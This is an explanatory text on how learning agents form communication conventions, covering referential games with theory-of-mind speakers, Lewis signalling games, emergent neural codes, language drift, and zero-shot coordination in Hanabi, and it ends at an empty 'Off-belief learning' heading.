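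Before speaking, the speaker goes through every word and predicts the belief the listener would have after hearing it. A second network, the Q-network, takes that prediction and the true target and rates the word:

Q(O, o\*, b, m) = E[ 1(a = o\*) + 1(a = wait) · max over m′ of Q(O, o\*, b′, m′) ] − c(m)

O is the set of candidates, o\* is the target, b is the speaker's estimate of the listener's current belief, and m is the word, with cost c(m). After the word, the listener has belief b′ and takes action a. The first term is 1 if the listener picks the target. The second term adds the value of the best next word, but only if the listener waits. The speaker chooses among the words with Boltzmann rationality.

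Yuan and colleagues allowed only one word per game in their experiments, so the waiting term drops out and Q is the chance that the listener picks the target, minus the cost of the word. The formula allows for planning over several messages, but the published experiments don't test whether the trained network can do this.

The speaker's training minimizes two losses together, L_Q + λ · L_obv, where λ sets the balance between them:

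L_Q = average of [ r + γ · max over m′ of Q′(O, o\*, b′, m′) − Q(O, o\*, b, m) ]²

L_obv = average of [ − Σₒ b_L(o) · log f(o) ]

The first is the standard Q-learning loss. It moves the rating of a word towards the reward r that followed plus the discounted value of continuing, which Q′, an older copy of the network, estimates. The second compares f, the belief the speaker predicted, with b_L, the belief the listener formed. If the listener gives the blue sphere 0.9 and the cone 0.1 after "blue", and the speaker predicted 0.5 for each, the loss is 0.69. An exact prediction gives 0.33, the lowest possible loss for that belief.

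The listener learns from reward alone and is never told what to believe. Its learning algorithm, REINFORCE, makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The listener samples its choice directly from its belief, so if it gives the sphere a probability of 0.6, it picks the sphere 60% of the time.

As a result, the learned "belief" can be more certain than the evidence justifies. Suppose the correct belief after "blue" is 0.6 for the sphere and 0.4 for the cone, as it was for the pragmatic listener. A listener that draws its choice from that belief wins 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the games in which it hears "blue". A listener that is certain of the sphere wins 60%. Reward therefore pushes the listener towards certainty, and an engineer who inspects the network should not take a belief of 0.99 as a 99% chance.

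### Taking turns

In the first half of each training phase, the speaker learns while the listener stays fixed, and in the second half they swap. If both learned at once, each would be adapting to a partner that had already changed. Keeping one fixed gives the other an ordinary single-agent problem. Because they share the reward, an agent that finds its best response to a fixed partner cannot lower the pair's score.

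The score can still get stuck. If the speaker says "blue" for everything and the listener always picks the red sphere, neither gains by changing alone, because the listener ignores the words and the words carry no information. A pair that starts from a literal listener avoids this because the speaker's words affect the listener's choices from the beginning.

With the three objects, a literal listener and a speaker who picks any true word at random win two games in three. If each agent in training finds its best response and breaks ties evenly, the speaker first learns to say "red" for the red sphere and "cone" for the cone, because those words always work. For the blue sphere, "blue" and "sphere" each work half the time, so it keeps using both. The pair then wins five games in six. Next, the listener trains. It hears "blue" only when the target is the blue sphere, so it learns to pick the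 blue sphere, and the pair wins every game. The word "blue" is still true of two objects, but it is now unambiguous because the speaker stopped using it for one of them.

Harder tables need more than one phase. Yuan and Zhu give an example with four sets of numbers, where a message is any number in the target set. The table shows this example step by step, with the same idealized agents.

| Target | Sent in phase 1 | Listener then picks the target after | Sent in phase 2 |
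|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| {1, 2, 4, 6} | 1, 2 or 6 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| {4, 5, 6} | 5 or 6 | 6 | 6 |
| {4, 5} | 5 | 5 | 5 |

After the speaker's first turn, the pair wins 62.5% of games. The message 6 is still ambiguous, but the speaker sends it for {4, 5, 6} half the time and for {1, 2, 4, 6} a third of the time, so the listener learns to pick {4, 5, 6}, which raises the win rate to 79%. On its second turn, the speaker stops sending 6 for {1, 2, 4, 6} and 5 for {4, 5, 6}, and the pair wins every game. Real networks learn less cleanly, but in the same way, with each agent using the other's habits as evidence.

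### Recursive teaching dimension

Yuan and colleagues use a benchmark from computational learning theory for the fewest messages a cooperative pair could need. A teaching set is a set of examples that rules out every candidate except the target. The teaching dimension of a table is the size of the smallest teaching set for the candidate that needs the most examples. For the three objects it is 2, because a literal listener needs both "blue" and "sphere" to find the blue sphere.

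The recursive teaching dimension (RTD) accounts for cooperation. It is computed in rounds, each of which removes the candidates that need the fewest examples among those remaining. The RTD is the largest number of examples needed in any round. With the three objects, the red sphere and the cone need one word each, and once they are removed only the blue sphere is left, so the RTD is 1. *Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression* (Doliwa, Fan and colleagues, 2014) connects the RTD to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a class of concepts is, which governs how many random examples a learner needs.

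Yuan and colleagues call a target level 0 if some word is true of it and of no other candidate, level 1 if that becomes so after one round of removal, and so on. In their experiments, the pair identified level 0 targets perfectly after the first phase, and accuracy on higher levels mostly rose in later phases. In this sense the learned code approximates the RTD, but the match isn't exact. In the number example, {4, 5} is a level 3 target, yet idealized agents settle all four sets by the middle of the second phase.

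The RTD also allows negative teaching examples, such as "does not contain 2", while the speaker in the game can only name something the target has, so a table with an RTD of 1 may still be unsolvable with one truthful word. For example, the sets {1}, {2} and {1, 2} have an RTD of 1, and "does not contain 2" singles out {1}. But the speaker's only true messages are 1 and 2, and two messages are not enough to distinguish three targets.

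### Accuracy with four and seven candidates

The candidates in the experiments were either sets of up to four numbers from 0 to 9 (up to five from 0 to 11 in games with seven candidates) or computer-generated images of single objects that varied in colour, shape, size and position. Each number or attribute had its own message. The two players saw the candidates in different orders, so the speaker could not identify a candidate by its place in the order. Training took three phases of 20,000 iterations each.

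Yuan and colleagues compared their pair with two earlier methods by Angeliki Lazaridou and collaborators. In the 2017 method, the speaker sees all the candidates but does not simulate the listener's reaction. In the 2018 method, the speaker sees only the target. Neither method had official code, so Yuan and colleagues wrote their own versions. They searched for good settings and trained each version for 100,000 iterations. Hard games are the 10% of games in which the other candidates most resemble the target. The figures are percentages of games won. Random guessing would win 25% of games with four candidates and 14% with seven.

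| Method | Numbers, 4 | Numbers, 7 | Images, 4 | Images, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 method, all games | 79.1 | 64.2 | 86.9 | 77.3 |
| 2017 method, all games | 96.8 | 80.8 | 97.0 | 88.2 |
| Yuan and colleagues, all games | 98.9 | 93.2 | 99.6 | 97.4 |
| 2018 method, hard games | 79.3 | 67.2 | 86.9 | 77.2 |
| 2017 method, hard games | 91.5 | 66.2 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Yuan and colleagues, hard games | 98.1 | 88.3 | 98.8 | 94.1 |

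With four candidates, the older speaker that sees the whole table already does well, so there is little room for improvement. With seven number sets, the new method cuts the error rate from 19.2% to 6.8%. The gap widens in hard games. With seven candidates, the 2017 method loses 15 to 20 points in these games, while the new method loses 3 to 5. After training on 70% of the number sets, the new method also won 99.1% of four-candidate games and 93.0% of seven-candidate games made up of the unseen 30%.

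In one of the image games, the pair communicated more than the words literally meant. The target was a small green ellipsoid in the upper right. The other objects were a small blue ellipsoid, a large green cylinder, also in the upper right, and a small magenta cylinder. No single word fits only the target. But the speaker would have said "blue", "large" or "magenta" for the other objects, so the listener can infer that "ellipsoid" or "upper right" means the target.

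Most failures came from tables with an RTD above 1, where one word can't be enough, or from targets at level 2 or higher. Level 2 targets appeared in only 3% of number games and 0.02% of image games with four candidates, so the agents had little reason to learn them. Accuracy on these targets fell late in training.

These results are stronger evidence for the complete method than for the contribution of its theory of mind. Unlike the older agents, the new ones model their partner, but they also take turns, have Bayes' rule built in, and give the speaker access to the listener's beliefs during training. Yuan and colleagues did not test the method with each of these features removed separately.

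### Starting from human meanings

Agents that start from random weights won't necessarily use the message "red" for red things. Yuan and colleagues therefore first train each belief-update network by itself to reproduce the literal Bayesian update, so that each message stands for the attribute it names before the two agents play together. This Bayesian pretraining also makes mistakes easier to diagnose, because a person can see the literal meaning of a failed message.

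Joint training could still change those meanings. To test for this, Yuan and colleagues renamed the attributes between the two players. Suppose the speaker sees (0, 1, 5, 8), (0, 4, 6), (4, 8, 9) and (0, 1, 4, 5), and sends 4. If the renaming adds 1 to every number, with 9 becoming 0, the listener sees (1, 2, 6, 9), (1, 5, 7), (5, 9, 0) and (1, 2, 5, 6), and receives 5. A message that means "the target contains this number" still works as well as before, but a private convention tied to particular numbers, such as sending 4 for any set with an 8 and no 0, does not. The next table gives the results for number sets from Yuan's dissertation. All three methods had the pretraining.

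| Method | 4 candidates, same | 4 candidates, renamed | 7 candidates, same | 7 candidates, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 method | 81.5 | 59.5 | 74.9 | 35.0 |
| 2017 method | 98.6 | 52.3 | 93.0 | 33.3 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 98.1 | 97.5 | 88.2 | 73.9 |

Without renaming, the new method has a large lead in accuracy only when agents invent their codes from nothing, and those agents are the least useful to a person. Pretraining, which starts both methods from human meanings, removes that lead. With seven number sets, it raised the 2017 method from 80.8% to 93.0% and lowered the new method from 93.2% to 88.2%, putting the older method ahead. The pretrained methods tie at 91.2% with seven images and are within two points of each other with four candidates of either kind.

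The new method preserves meaning better than the 2017 method does. Under renaming, the 2017 method wins only about a third of games with seven number sets, so most of its success depended on habits tied to particular numbers. The new method loses 14 points, which is much better but still suggests some private habits. Yuan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the alternating schedule. While the listener is fixed, a speaker that abandons the existing meanings immediately scores lower, so it keeps the parts of the code that work.

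The renaming test alone cannot show that a message is true, because a pair that always named something the target lacked would pass it just as well. A separate check used images of unfamiliar objects to test whether messages were true. The new speaker named a real attribute of the target in 98.8% of games with four candidates and 98.1% with seven, compared with 74.5% and 79.1% for the 2017 method. The new speaker also chose different true words for the same target when the other candidates changed, and tended to avoid attributes that the others shared.

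Yuan and colleagues suggest that robots could start from natural language in this way and improve on it without becoming unreadable, but none of these tests involved people. A true word may still mislead a person who doesn't follow the reasoning behind it, which can easily happen when the reasoning takes several rounds. In the four-set example, someone who receives 5 for {4, 5} has to work out that the speaker would have sent 6 for {4, 5, 6}.

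### What the designers still supply

Much of this learned system is hand-designed. People chose the messages, wrote Bayes' rule into the network, started every game from equal probabilities and limited the speaker to a single estimate of the listener's belief. During training, the speaker also sees the listener's exact belief after every message, which no partner of a human can do. It doesn't have to rely on its own predictions until testing.

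A companion paper, *Emergence of Theory of Mind Collaboration in Multiagent Systems* (Yuan, Fu and colleagues, 2021), gives agents less access to their partners' beliefs during training. Each agent gets only a coarse version of its partner's belief, such as one guess drawn from it, though the partners also reveal their private information after each game. The agents, again all machines, play games in which both have private information, such as finding a meeting time that fits two private calendars. The method did worse than one rival, COMA, in the scheduling game, but it beat all the rivals by a wide margin when agents had to work in newly assigned groups.

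With people, a machine could instead look for outward signs of belief, such as gaze. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) trains a speaker built on a vision-language model. Training alternates between playing reference games and updating the speaker, with rewards based on where a listener would look while hearing the description. Its descriptions were much closer to a pragmatic speaker's than those of speakers rewarded only for the listener's final choice. The listener in training was a model that had learned to estimate human gaze, so this method also leaves interaction with a real partner for later.

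### The characterization loop

Yuan and Zhu later generalized the referential game into an account of how partners adapt to each other. They describe three nested loops. In the reflection loop, the partners work out what a single message means and why the sender chose it. In the learning loop, a series of messages brings the student's knowledge close enough to the teacher's for one task. In the characterization loop, which runs across many tasks, the partners learn each other's belief-update and value functions and adapt their own to fit. A communication norm has formed once their estimates of each other stop changing.

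In the referential game, interpreting "blue" is part of the reflection loop, each game is one task, and the three training phases make up the characterization loop. Yuan and Zhu propose ending the characterization loop once the partners cooperate well on a wide range of unseen tasks. Stable estimates alone are weak evidence of good cooperation, because the speaker who says "blue" for everything and the listener who ignores it never change their habits and understand each other perfectly, even though the word conveys nothing.

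The loop is more a framework than a method, and it can take a long time to run. In the referential game, training takes 60,000 iterations, each with at least one game. At ten seconds a game, a human partner would need about 167 hours, and would probably change their habits long before the end. The result also fits only the pair that trained together, so training must start again with each new partner. Yuan and Zhu suggest describing students by a few parameters, such as how much they remember, and having the teacher keep a probability distribution over those parameters. After practising with many kinds of student, the teacher could identify a new one from a few exchanges and adjust to it. They compare this to ad hoc teamwork, in which agents must cooperate without having trained together, and note that research on machine teaching had hardly explored it.

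## How conventions emerge between learning agents

Yuan and colleagues' pretrained agents started with words that already had human meanings. Conventions can also form between agents whose signals mean nothing at first. The simplest model of this is the Lewis signalling game, from David Lewis's 1969 book on convention. A speaker sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. A listener sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Each state has exactly one right act, and both players earn 1 point if the listener chooses it and nothing otherwise.

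### Two lights and four urns

Suppose the speaker knows whether somebody needs a cup or a plate, which are equally likely, and can flash a red or a green light. The listener then fetches a cup or a plate. In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues study a way of learning this game that requires no reasoning about the partner. The speaker has one urn for "cup" and one for "plate", each starting with one red and one green ball. The listener has an urn for each light, each starting with one cup ball and one plate ball. Both players draw at random from the relevant urn, do what the ball shows and put it back. If the listener fetches the right item, each player adds another ball of the kind just drawn to the same urn; otherwise, the urns stay the same.

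The table shows one possible run. It lists only the speaker's ball counts because the listener's always match. For example, the red light's urn holds as many cup balls as the cup's urn holds red balls.

| Round | Needed | Light | Fetched | Cup urn: red, green | Plate urn: red, green | Chance of success next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 50% |
| 1 | Cup | Red | Cup | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 51% |
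| 2 | Plate | Red | Cup | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 51% |
| 3 | Plate | Green | Plate | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 56% |
| 4 | Cup | Red | Cup | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 59% |

The success in round 1 was luck, but it makes the speaker more likely to flash red for a cup and the listener more likely to fetch a cup after red. It also affects signals for a plate, which nobody has needed yet. The speaker still uses either light equally often for a plate, but the listener now fetches a plate a third of the time after red and half the time after green. When somebody needs a plate, the pair succeeds by using green a quarter of the time and by using red a sixth of the time. Green is starting to mean "plate", although neither player has any concept of a code. If the first success had come with green, the same process would have favoured the opposite code.

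The signalling game builds habits more strongly than a single ordinary urn would. *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018) describes an urn in which the chance of drawing a colour depends on its number of balls raised to a power α. One colour takes over if α is above 1, and the colours even out if α is below 1. An ordinary urn has α = 1, the boundary between these two outcomes. In the signalling game, each player draws in the ordinary way, but they add balls only when both draws fit, so the same count enters the calculation twice. This has roughly the effect of a higher α.

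People playing such games in experiments seem to use a similarly simple method. According to *How signaling conventions are established* (2021), they often keep a signal that worked and change one that failed, though not after every failure.

### Perfect codes and ambiguous ones

Argiento and colleagues proved that with two equally likely states, the share of successful rounds tends to 1 with probability 1, and each of the two perfect codes emerges half the time. The hard part was ruling out "babbling", in which the speaker flashes lights at random and the listener ignores them. The proof multiplies the two counts that favour one code and subtracts the product of the two that favour the other. In the run above, this difference goes from 0 to 1, stays there after the failure, then rises to 3 and then 5. When the counts are measured as shares of the total, any difference grows on average, so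 the pair cannot settle at zero. Skyrms reports a parallel result in *Signals* for strategies that spread by evolution, where every equilibrium other than a perfect code is unstable.

Convergence can still be slow. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, ran the two-state game 1,000 times, and three runs were below 80% success after a million rounds.

With more states, some pairs never approach a perfect code. In Barrett's simulations, this happened in 9.6% of runs with three states and three signals, 21.9% with four of each, and 59.4% with eight. The failed three-state runs all produced the same kind of code, which succeeded about two thirds of the time. If the kitchen example also had a bowl and a blue light, such a pair might use both red and blue for "cup" and green for both "plate" and "bowl". In one of Barrett's runs, the listener took the ambiguous signal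 to mean one state 62% of the time and the other 38%.

Neither player can repair this code alone. If the speaker flashes blue for a bowl, the listener still brings a cup. If the listener brings a bowl after blue, that is also wrong, because the speaker still uses blue only for cups. They would have to change together, and urn learning gives them no way to coordinate the change.

*Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) proved that a pair can stay stuck, which a simulation can't show. The expected payoff rises on average and converges, but not necessarily to its maximum. The pair can settle permanently on any code that uses every signal, covers every state and never gives a second signal to a state that shares one with another state. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues) gives an example with four states, in which one state has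 two signals, two others share one, and the pair succeeds three times in four.

Agents are less likely to develop a perfect code when some states are more probable than others. When one of three states came up 80% of the time, none of Barrett's 100 runs approached a perfect code. In 37 of them, the agents ended at 80% success, which a listener could achieve by ignoring the signal and always choosing the act that suits the most common state.

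The learning rule strongly affects how often runs succeed. With four states, removing one ball after each failure raised the share of successful runs from 78.1% to 99.2%, but removing two lowered it to 76%. With eight states, removing even one ball did more harm than good unless each success added more than one. Extra signals also helped. With three states, adding one cut the failure rate from 12% to 1.5%.

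Shearer's *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* presents a rule that needs no such tuning. In the usual method, the bowl's urn doesn't reflect that green is already used for plates. Shearer gives the speaker an urn for each signal rather than for each state, and fills it with balls for the states. The speaker goes through the signals in a fixed order, draws from each urn, and uses the first signal whose ball matches the current state. If no ball matches, the speaker stays silent and the round earns nothing. Once the green urn holds almost nothing but plates, green is rarely available for a bowl. The listener goes through the acts in the same way. Shearer proved that this pair always converges to a perfect code, for any number of states and any probabilities. The players still learn from rewards, and the improvement comes entirely from how the designer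 arranged what they learn.

### Why two pairs rarely agree

A perfect code assigns a different signal to each state. With three objects and three lights, there are three choices of light for the cup, two for the plate and one for the bowl, which makes six perfect codes. With N states and N signals, there are N! perfect codes, and all of them earn the same reward.

Suppose two pairs train separately on N states and every code is equally likely. The first pair's signal for a cup then means "cup" to the second pair's listener with probability 1/N. The same holds for every other state, so the two codes agree on one state on average, however many states there are. A speaker from one pair and a listener from the other therefore score no better on average than blind guessing, like the mixed pair in the three-object game. With three objects, the two codes are identical one time in six, agree on exactly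 one object half the time, and agree on nothing one time in three. With eight states, the chance of identical codes is 1 in 40,320.

The calculation holds only if nothing favours one code over another. In one of Shearer's simulations with five states, the first signal in the fixed order went to the most common state in 47.5% of runs, compared with the 20% expected from an even spread. Pairs that share such an order, or any other habit from outside the game, should agree with probability greater than 1/N. Training methods that suppress arbitrary conventions are also meant to break the tie between equally good codes.

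### Codes that neural networks invent

Neural networks can learn signalling games with far more states than urns could handle, but the codes they develop can be hard to interpret. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) showed two networks a pair of photographs drawn from 463 kinds of object, such as cats and apples. One network, the speaker, was also given the identity of the target photograph and sent the other, the listener, a single symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. After 50,000 training games, the listener picked the target 99% to 100% of the time. Yuan and colleagues later used this method as their 2017 comparison.

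To test whether the symbols resembled words, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped objects by the symbol the speaker used most for them and checked how well the groups matched 20 human categories, such as weapons and mammals. The best match was 46%, compared with 19% for a random assignment. One kind of speaker used only two symbols, which roughly separated living things from non-living ones. A listener who knew only that distinction would have had to guess between a cat and a cow. The agents succeeded 99% of the time, so the symbols must also have carried some comparison between the two photographs that has no simple name in English.

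Success is therefore weak evidence that a code is readable. Lazaridou and colleagues then showed the players different photographs of the same kinds of object, so that a symbol could not refer to details of one image. The match with human categories rose by about four to seven points.

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, looked for the conditions that produce a compositional code, in which the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts. One agent saw one of 64 objects, which varied in colour, shape and style, with four possible values for each. The other had to identify two of these attributes by asking two one-symbol questions. The agents trained on 80% of the objects and reached near-perfect scores in every version of the game.

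When each agent had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and used a pair of symbols to label the whole object. The agents succeeded only 25.6% of the time on objects they had not seen in training, because they had no label for a new object. Even with three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, one for each attribute value, the answering agent spread each pair of attributes over both answers instead of using one symbol per value. The second answer could therefore be understood only together with the first.

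Kottur and colleagues found that a compositional code appeared only when they reduced the answering agent's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between questions. Without memory, the agent could not build a code that spanned two answers, so it had to answer each question independently. Each question symbol came to stand for one attribute, and each answer symbol had a fixed meaning for a given question.

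A newcomer to this code would have to learn only three questions and twelve answers rather than a list of 64 objects. But the code is just as arbitrary as a list. There are 3! × (4!)³, or 82,944, ways to assign the meanings, so a pair trained separately would probably have a different code.

Neural codes can also be inefficient. In human languages, frequent words tend to be short. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), Chaabouni and colleagues found the reverse, with the longest messages going to the most frequent inputs. Long messages are easier for the listener to tell apart, and the speaker faced no penalty for sending them. When training included a penalty for length, the human pattern began to appear. *Generative Emergent Communication* (Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the signalling game that instead penalizes messages the listener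 would find surprising, using surprise as a measure of how hard they are to process.

### Structure in the listener

Even when a speaker's messages have meaningful parts, the listener may not use them. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) gives the example of guessing whether a professor will wear a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One speaker signals the type of clothing and another signals the colour. The standard listener has four urns, one for each combination of signals. After training, it always picks the right outfit, but it has learned nothing about either signal alone. If it receives the signal for a dress but the colour signal is lost, it should still expect a dress, but it has no urn for that case.

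Freeborn's remedy is to let the listener learn from each signal separately, or from the separate signals and the combination together, so that it keeps the partial information. As with Shearer's rule, the designer leaves the reward the same and changes only what each success reinforces. People don't seem to need this help, since in the experiments Freeborn reviews, they quickly reused the parts of a signal to interpret combinations they had never seen.

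### Language drift

When agents that start from human language then train only for reward, the meanings of their words can shift, a process known as language drift. In the three-object game, a trained pair reserves "blue" for the blue sphere. If the pair trains on this table alone, a listener that treats "blue" as "pick the blue sphere" earns as much reward as one that still connects the word with the colour. On a new table with a blue cone and a red sphere, the first listener might fetch the red sphere. Any code that works earns full reward, so once one agent's usage shifts and the other adapts, the reward gives them no incentive to return to the original meanings.

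The natural remedy is to keep human data in training. *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) varied the order in which agents imitated human language and practised through self-play. Agents that learned from human data first did better than those that invented a code before learning human language. Training a population of agents, rather than a single pair, improved the results further. Yuan and colleagues' alternating schedule also reduced drift but did not eliminate it.

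### Reasoning on top of a learned code

Another approach keeps the learned code unchanged and adds hand-designed reasoning when the agents use it. In *Incorporating Pragmatic Reasoning Communication into Emergent Language*, Kang, Wang and de Melo (2020) first trained two networks on a million games with computer-generated objects. The speaker described one of two objects using up to five symbols, and the listener picked the right one 90.1% of the time. Because the code mainly conveyed colour, this fell to 53% when the two objects had the same or similar colours.

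Kang and colleagues then froze the networks and tested several ways of reasoning about the partner. The table gives accuracy on the hard pairs.

| Reasoning added after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 53.0% |
| Speaker predicts the listener's choice | 55.6% |
| Both reason, with graded probabilities | 55.1% |
| Both reason, always choosing the best reply | 80.6% |
| Both work out which codes would always succeed | 94.0% |

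The speaker's reasoning barely helps on its own, because the listener reacts in much the same way to all the likely messages. The rational speech act model, in the third row, keeps the probabilities so close together that small differences between messages hardly affect the choice, whereas the fourth method turns any small difference into a firm decision.

The last method lists the codes that would let the pair succeed with either object and rates each by how well it fits the habits the networks have learned. If one code is best for both players, they use it. Otherwise, the speaker looks for a message that stands for the same object in every code still under consideration.

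The trained networks could already produce the messages that later improved their performance. Before reasoning, the speaker described nearly all yellow and white objects with the same string. Afterwards, it used a slightly different string for some white objects. That string had been useless while the listener did not expect it. The hand-designed reasoning let both players agree on how to use the learned messages, which improved performance on the hard pairs by up to 41 points.

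That agreement depends on knowing the partner well. The agents in the table had exact copies of each other's networks. When each agent instead used a model trained to imitate its partner, with outputs about 97% similar to the real ones, the best method's result fell from 94% to 69.9%. This is still well above 53%, but a machine is unlikely to have such an accurate model of a new person. The amount of calculation also grows quickly with the number of objects and messages. By Kang and colleagues' complexity formula, two objects and six messages need about 2,300 steps, and four objects and ten messages need about ten billion.

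### Drawings that work as signals

Built-in inference can also help agents establish a code. In *Visual Theory of Mind Enables the Invention of Proto-Writing* (2025), Spiegel, Gelfond and Konidaris introduced the Signification Game to study how pictures might have become writing. Each agent first learns to respond correctly to real images. The agents then communicate by drawing a few curves, and each listener has to choose the response the speaker intended.

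In the basic version, listeners interpret drawings with the same network they use for photographs. That works poorly for complicated things, because three curves never look enough like a palm tree to trigger the response to one. In the inferential version, a speaker prefers a drawing s that suggests the target rᵢ more strongly than it suggests anything else:

P_send(s | rᵢ) ∝ fᵢ(s) / Σⱼ≠ᵢ fⱼ(s)

Here fᵢ(s) is how strongly the drawing triggers the network's response to rᵢ. The listener reverses this with Bayes' rule and adds a correction for things that are hard to draw:

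P_recv(rᵢ | s) ∝ P_send(s | rᵢ) · P(rᵢ) · P_ref(rᵢ)

P_ref is 1 divided by the average response to rᵢ over all drawings, so it is large for anything that drawings seldom resemble.

In an invented example, a scribble triggers "spider" at 0.30, "tree" at 0.20 and "snake" at 0.05, while the average scribble triggers them at 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10. A listener that treats the scribble as a photograph chooses the spider. The speaker's score for each label is its value divided by the sum of the other two, which gives 0.30/0.25 = 1.2 for the spider, 0.57 for the tree and 0.1 for the snake. Dividing each score by the label's average gives 4, 11.4 and 1, so with equal priors the tree gets a probability of about 0.70. The slight resemblance to a tree is better evidence because most scribbles look a bit like spiders.

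With ten kinds of object, from bicycles to palm trees, agents that used this inference conveyed about half of them almost immediately and reached high success rates after about 300 rounds of training. Agents without it struggled for hundreds of rounds. Removing P_ref made communication worse, so the correction itself helps. Speakers that used the inference also had another advantage at first, because they could make ten drawings and send the best one.

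The agents estimate all these quantities from their own perception and assume that their partners see things the same way. That assumption is reasonable for networks trained on the same images, but a person might see something else in the scribble.

The early drawings looked enough like their objects for a separate image classifier to recognise many of them. Over time, they became abstract symbols that only the agents could interpret. The same drift occurred in simpler versions of the game, where Spiegel and colleagues link it to how often agents see real images. As drawings by other agents replaced photographs, speakers had less reason to make their signals resemble objects. The inference rule helped the agents start with a readable code but did not require them to keep it.

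## Learned conventions with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi and Overcooked

A convention known only to the partners who learned it does no harm until one of them plays with someone else. Researchers have studied this situation mostly in two cooperative games, Hanabi and Overcooked.

Hanabi is a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The two-player version has 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5, and each player holds five cards. The players work together to build one stack per colour in rising order. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a hint token to point out every card of one colour or rank in the partner's hand. If a played card doesn't fit its stack, the players lose one of their three lives, and losing all three ends the game. The highest score is 25. Some researchers score a game as 0 if the players lose all three lives, and others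 let them keep their points, so results from different experiments are not always comparable.

Overcooked is the shared-kitchen game that Lim and colleagues adapted. Both players can see the whole kitchen, so the difficulty is dividing the work and staying out of each other's way.

A policy's self-play score is J(π, π), where J(π₁, π₂) is the average score when policy π₁ plays with policy π₂. To get a cross-play score, researchers train several agents separately and average J(πᵢ, πⱼ) over all pairs of different agents. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) defines zero-shot coordination strictly. The agents get no practice together, and their designers may agree beforehand on a training method but not on a strategy. Cross-play between separate runs of one method measures this kind of coordination. Playing with a person or an agent trained by a different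 method is a harder test.

The two scores can differ greatly. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a benchmark, separately trained agents scored only slightly above zero when they played together.

### How a convention enters a learned belief

In Hanabi, a player mainly needs beliefs about their own hand. Suppose the red stack is at 1 and a hint shows that one of the player's cards is red. The visible cards rule out every red card except two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and the 5. The hinted card is a playable 2 with probability 2/7, so a player who takes the hint literally would not play it.

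Now suppose the partner names red 60% of the time when the card is playable and 10% of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, this change to the partner model alone raises the probability to (2 × 0.6) / (2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.1), or 0.71, and makes playing the card look much better.

Most learned Hanabi agents don't do this calculation explicitly. A recurrent network summarizes the game so far as a list of numbers, and the reward shapes both the summary and the choice of move. Some agents are also trained to predict whether each of their own cards is playable. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) instead trains separate belief networks on games between already trained agents, some using games from several different agents. In each case, the likelihood comes from the partners in the training games, so a belief of 0.71 is badly wrong if a new partner names red to mean "discard this".

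### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues developed Other-Play, a method that discourages agents from relying on arbitrary choices. They illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same one, both earn its value, which is 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A pair trained by self-play settles on an arbitrary 1-point lever, so two agents from separate pairs match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would earn 0.9 by both choosing the tenth lever, which each can pick out because no other lever has the same value.

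Other-Play leads agents to that choice by changing what they maximize:

π* = argmax over π of E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

Here π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a random symmetry, a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Swapping the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry, so an agent that chooses one of them meets a partner who is equally likely to choose any of the nine, and earns 0.11 points on average. An agent that chooses the 0.9-point lever always matches its partner and earns 0.9.

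Hanabi's symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging its five colours. During training, Other-Play shuffles the colours differently for each player. A private rule such as "blue means discard your first card" then fails, because the partner may see that hint as green. Yuan and colleagues used the same kind of shuffling to test pairs that had already been trained.

Conventions that treat all colours alike can survive. For example, one of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". For each method, the table gives average scores for twelve agents that differed in their random starting weights and network design. The extra task is predicting which cards are playable.

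| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Standard with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Standard with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play barely lowers the self-play score. Used alone, the extra task raises the cross-play score slightly more than Other-Play does, perhaps because it encourages agents to act on what they can establish from the cards.

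Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, without any information about either. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. These averages include points from games in which they lost all three lives, which happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Both agents played the same 20 decks, but with different people, and the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 decks and lower on three. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random start, so a good cross-play score within one method is a poor guide to play with people.

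### Off-belief learning

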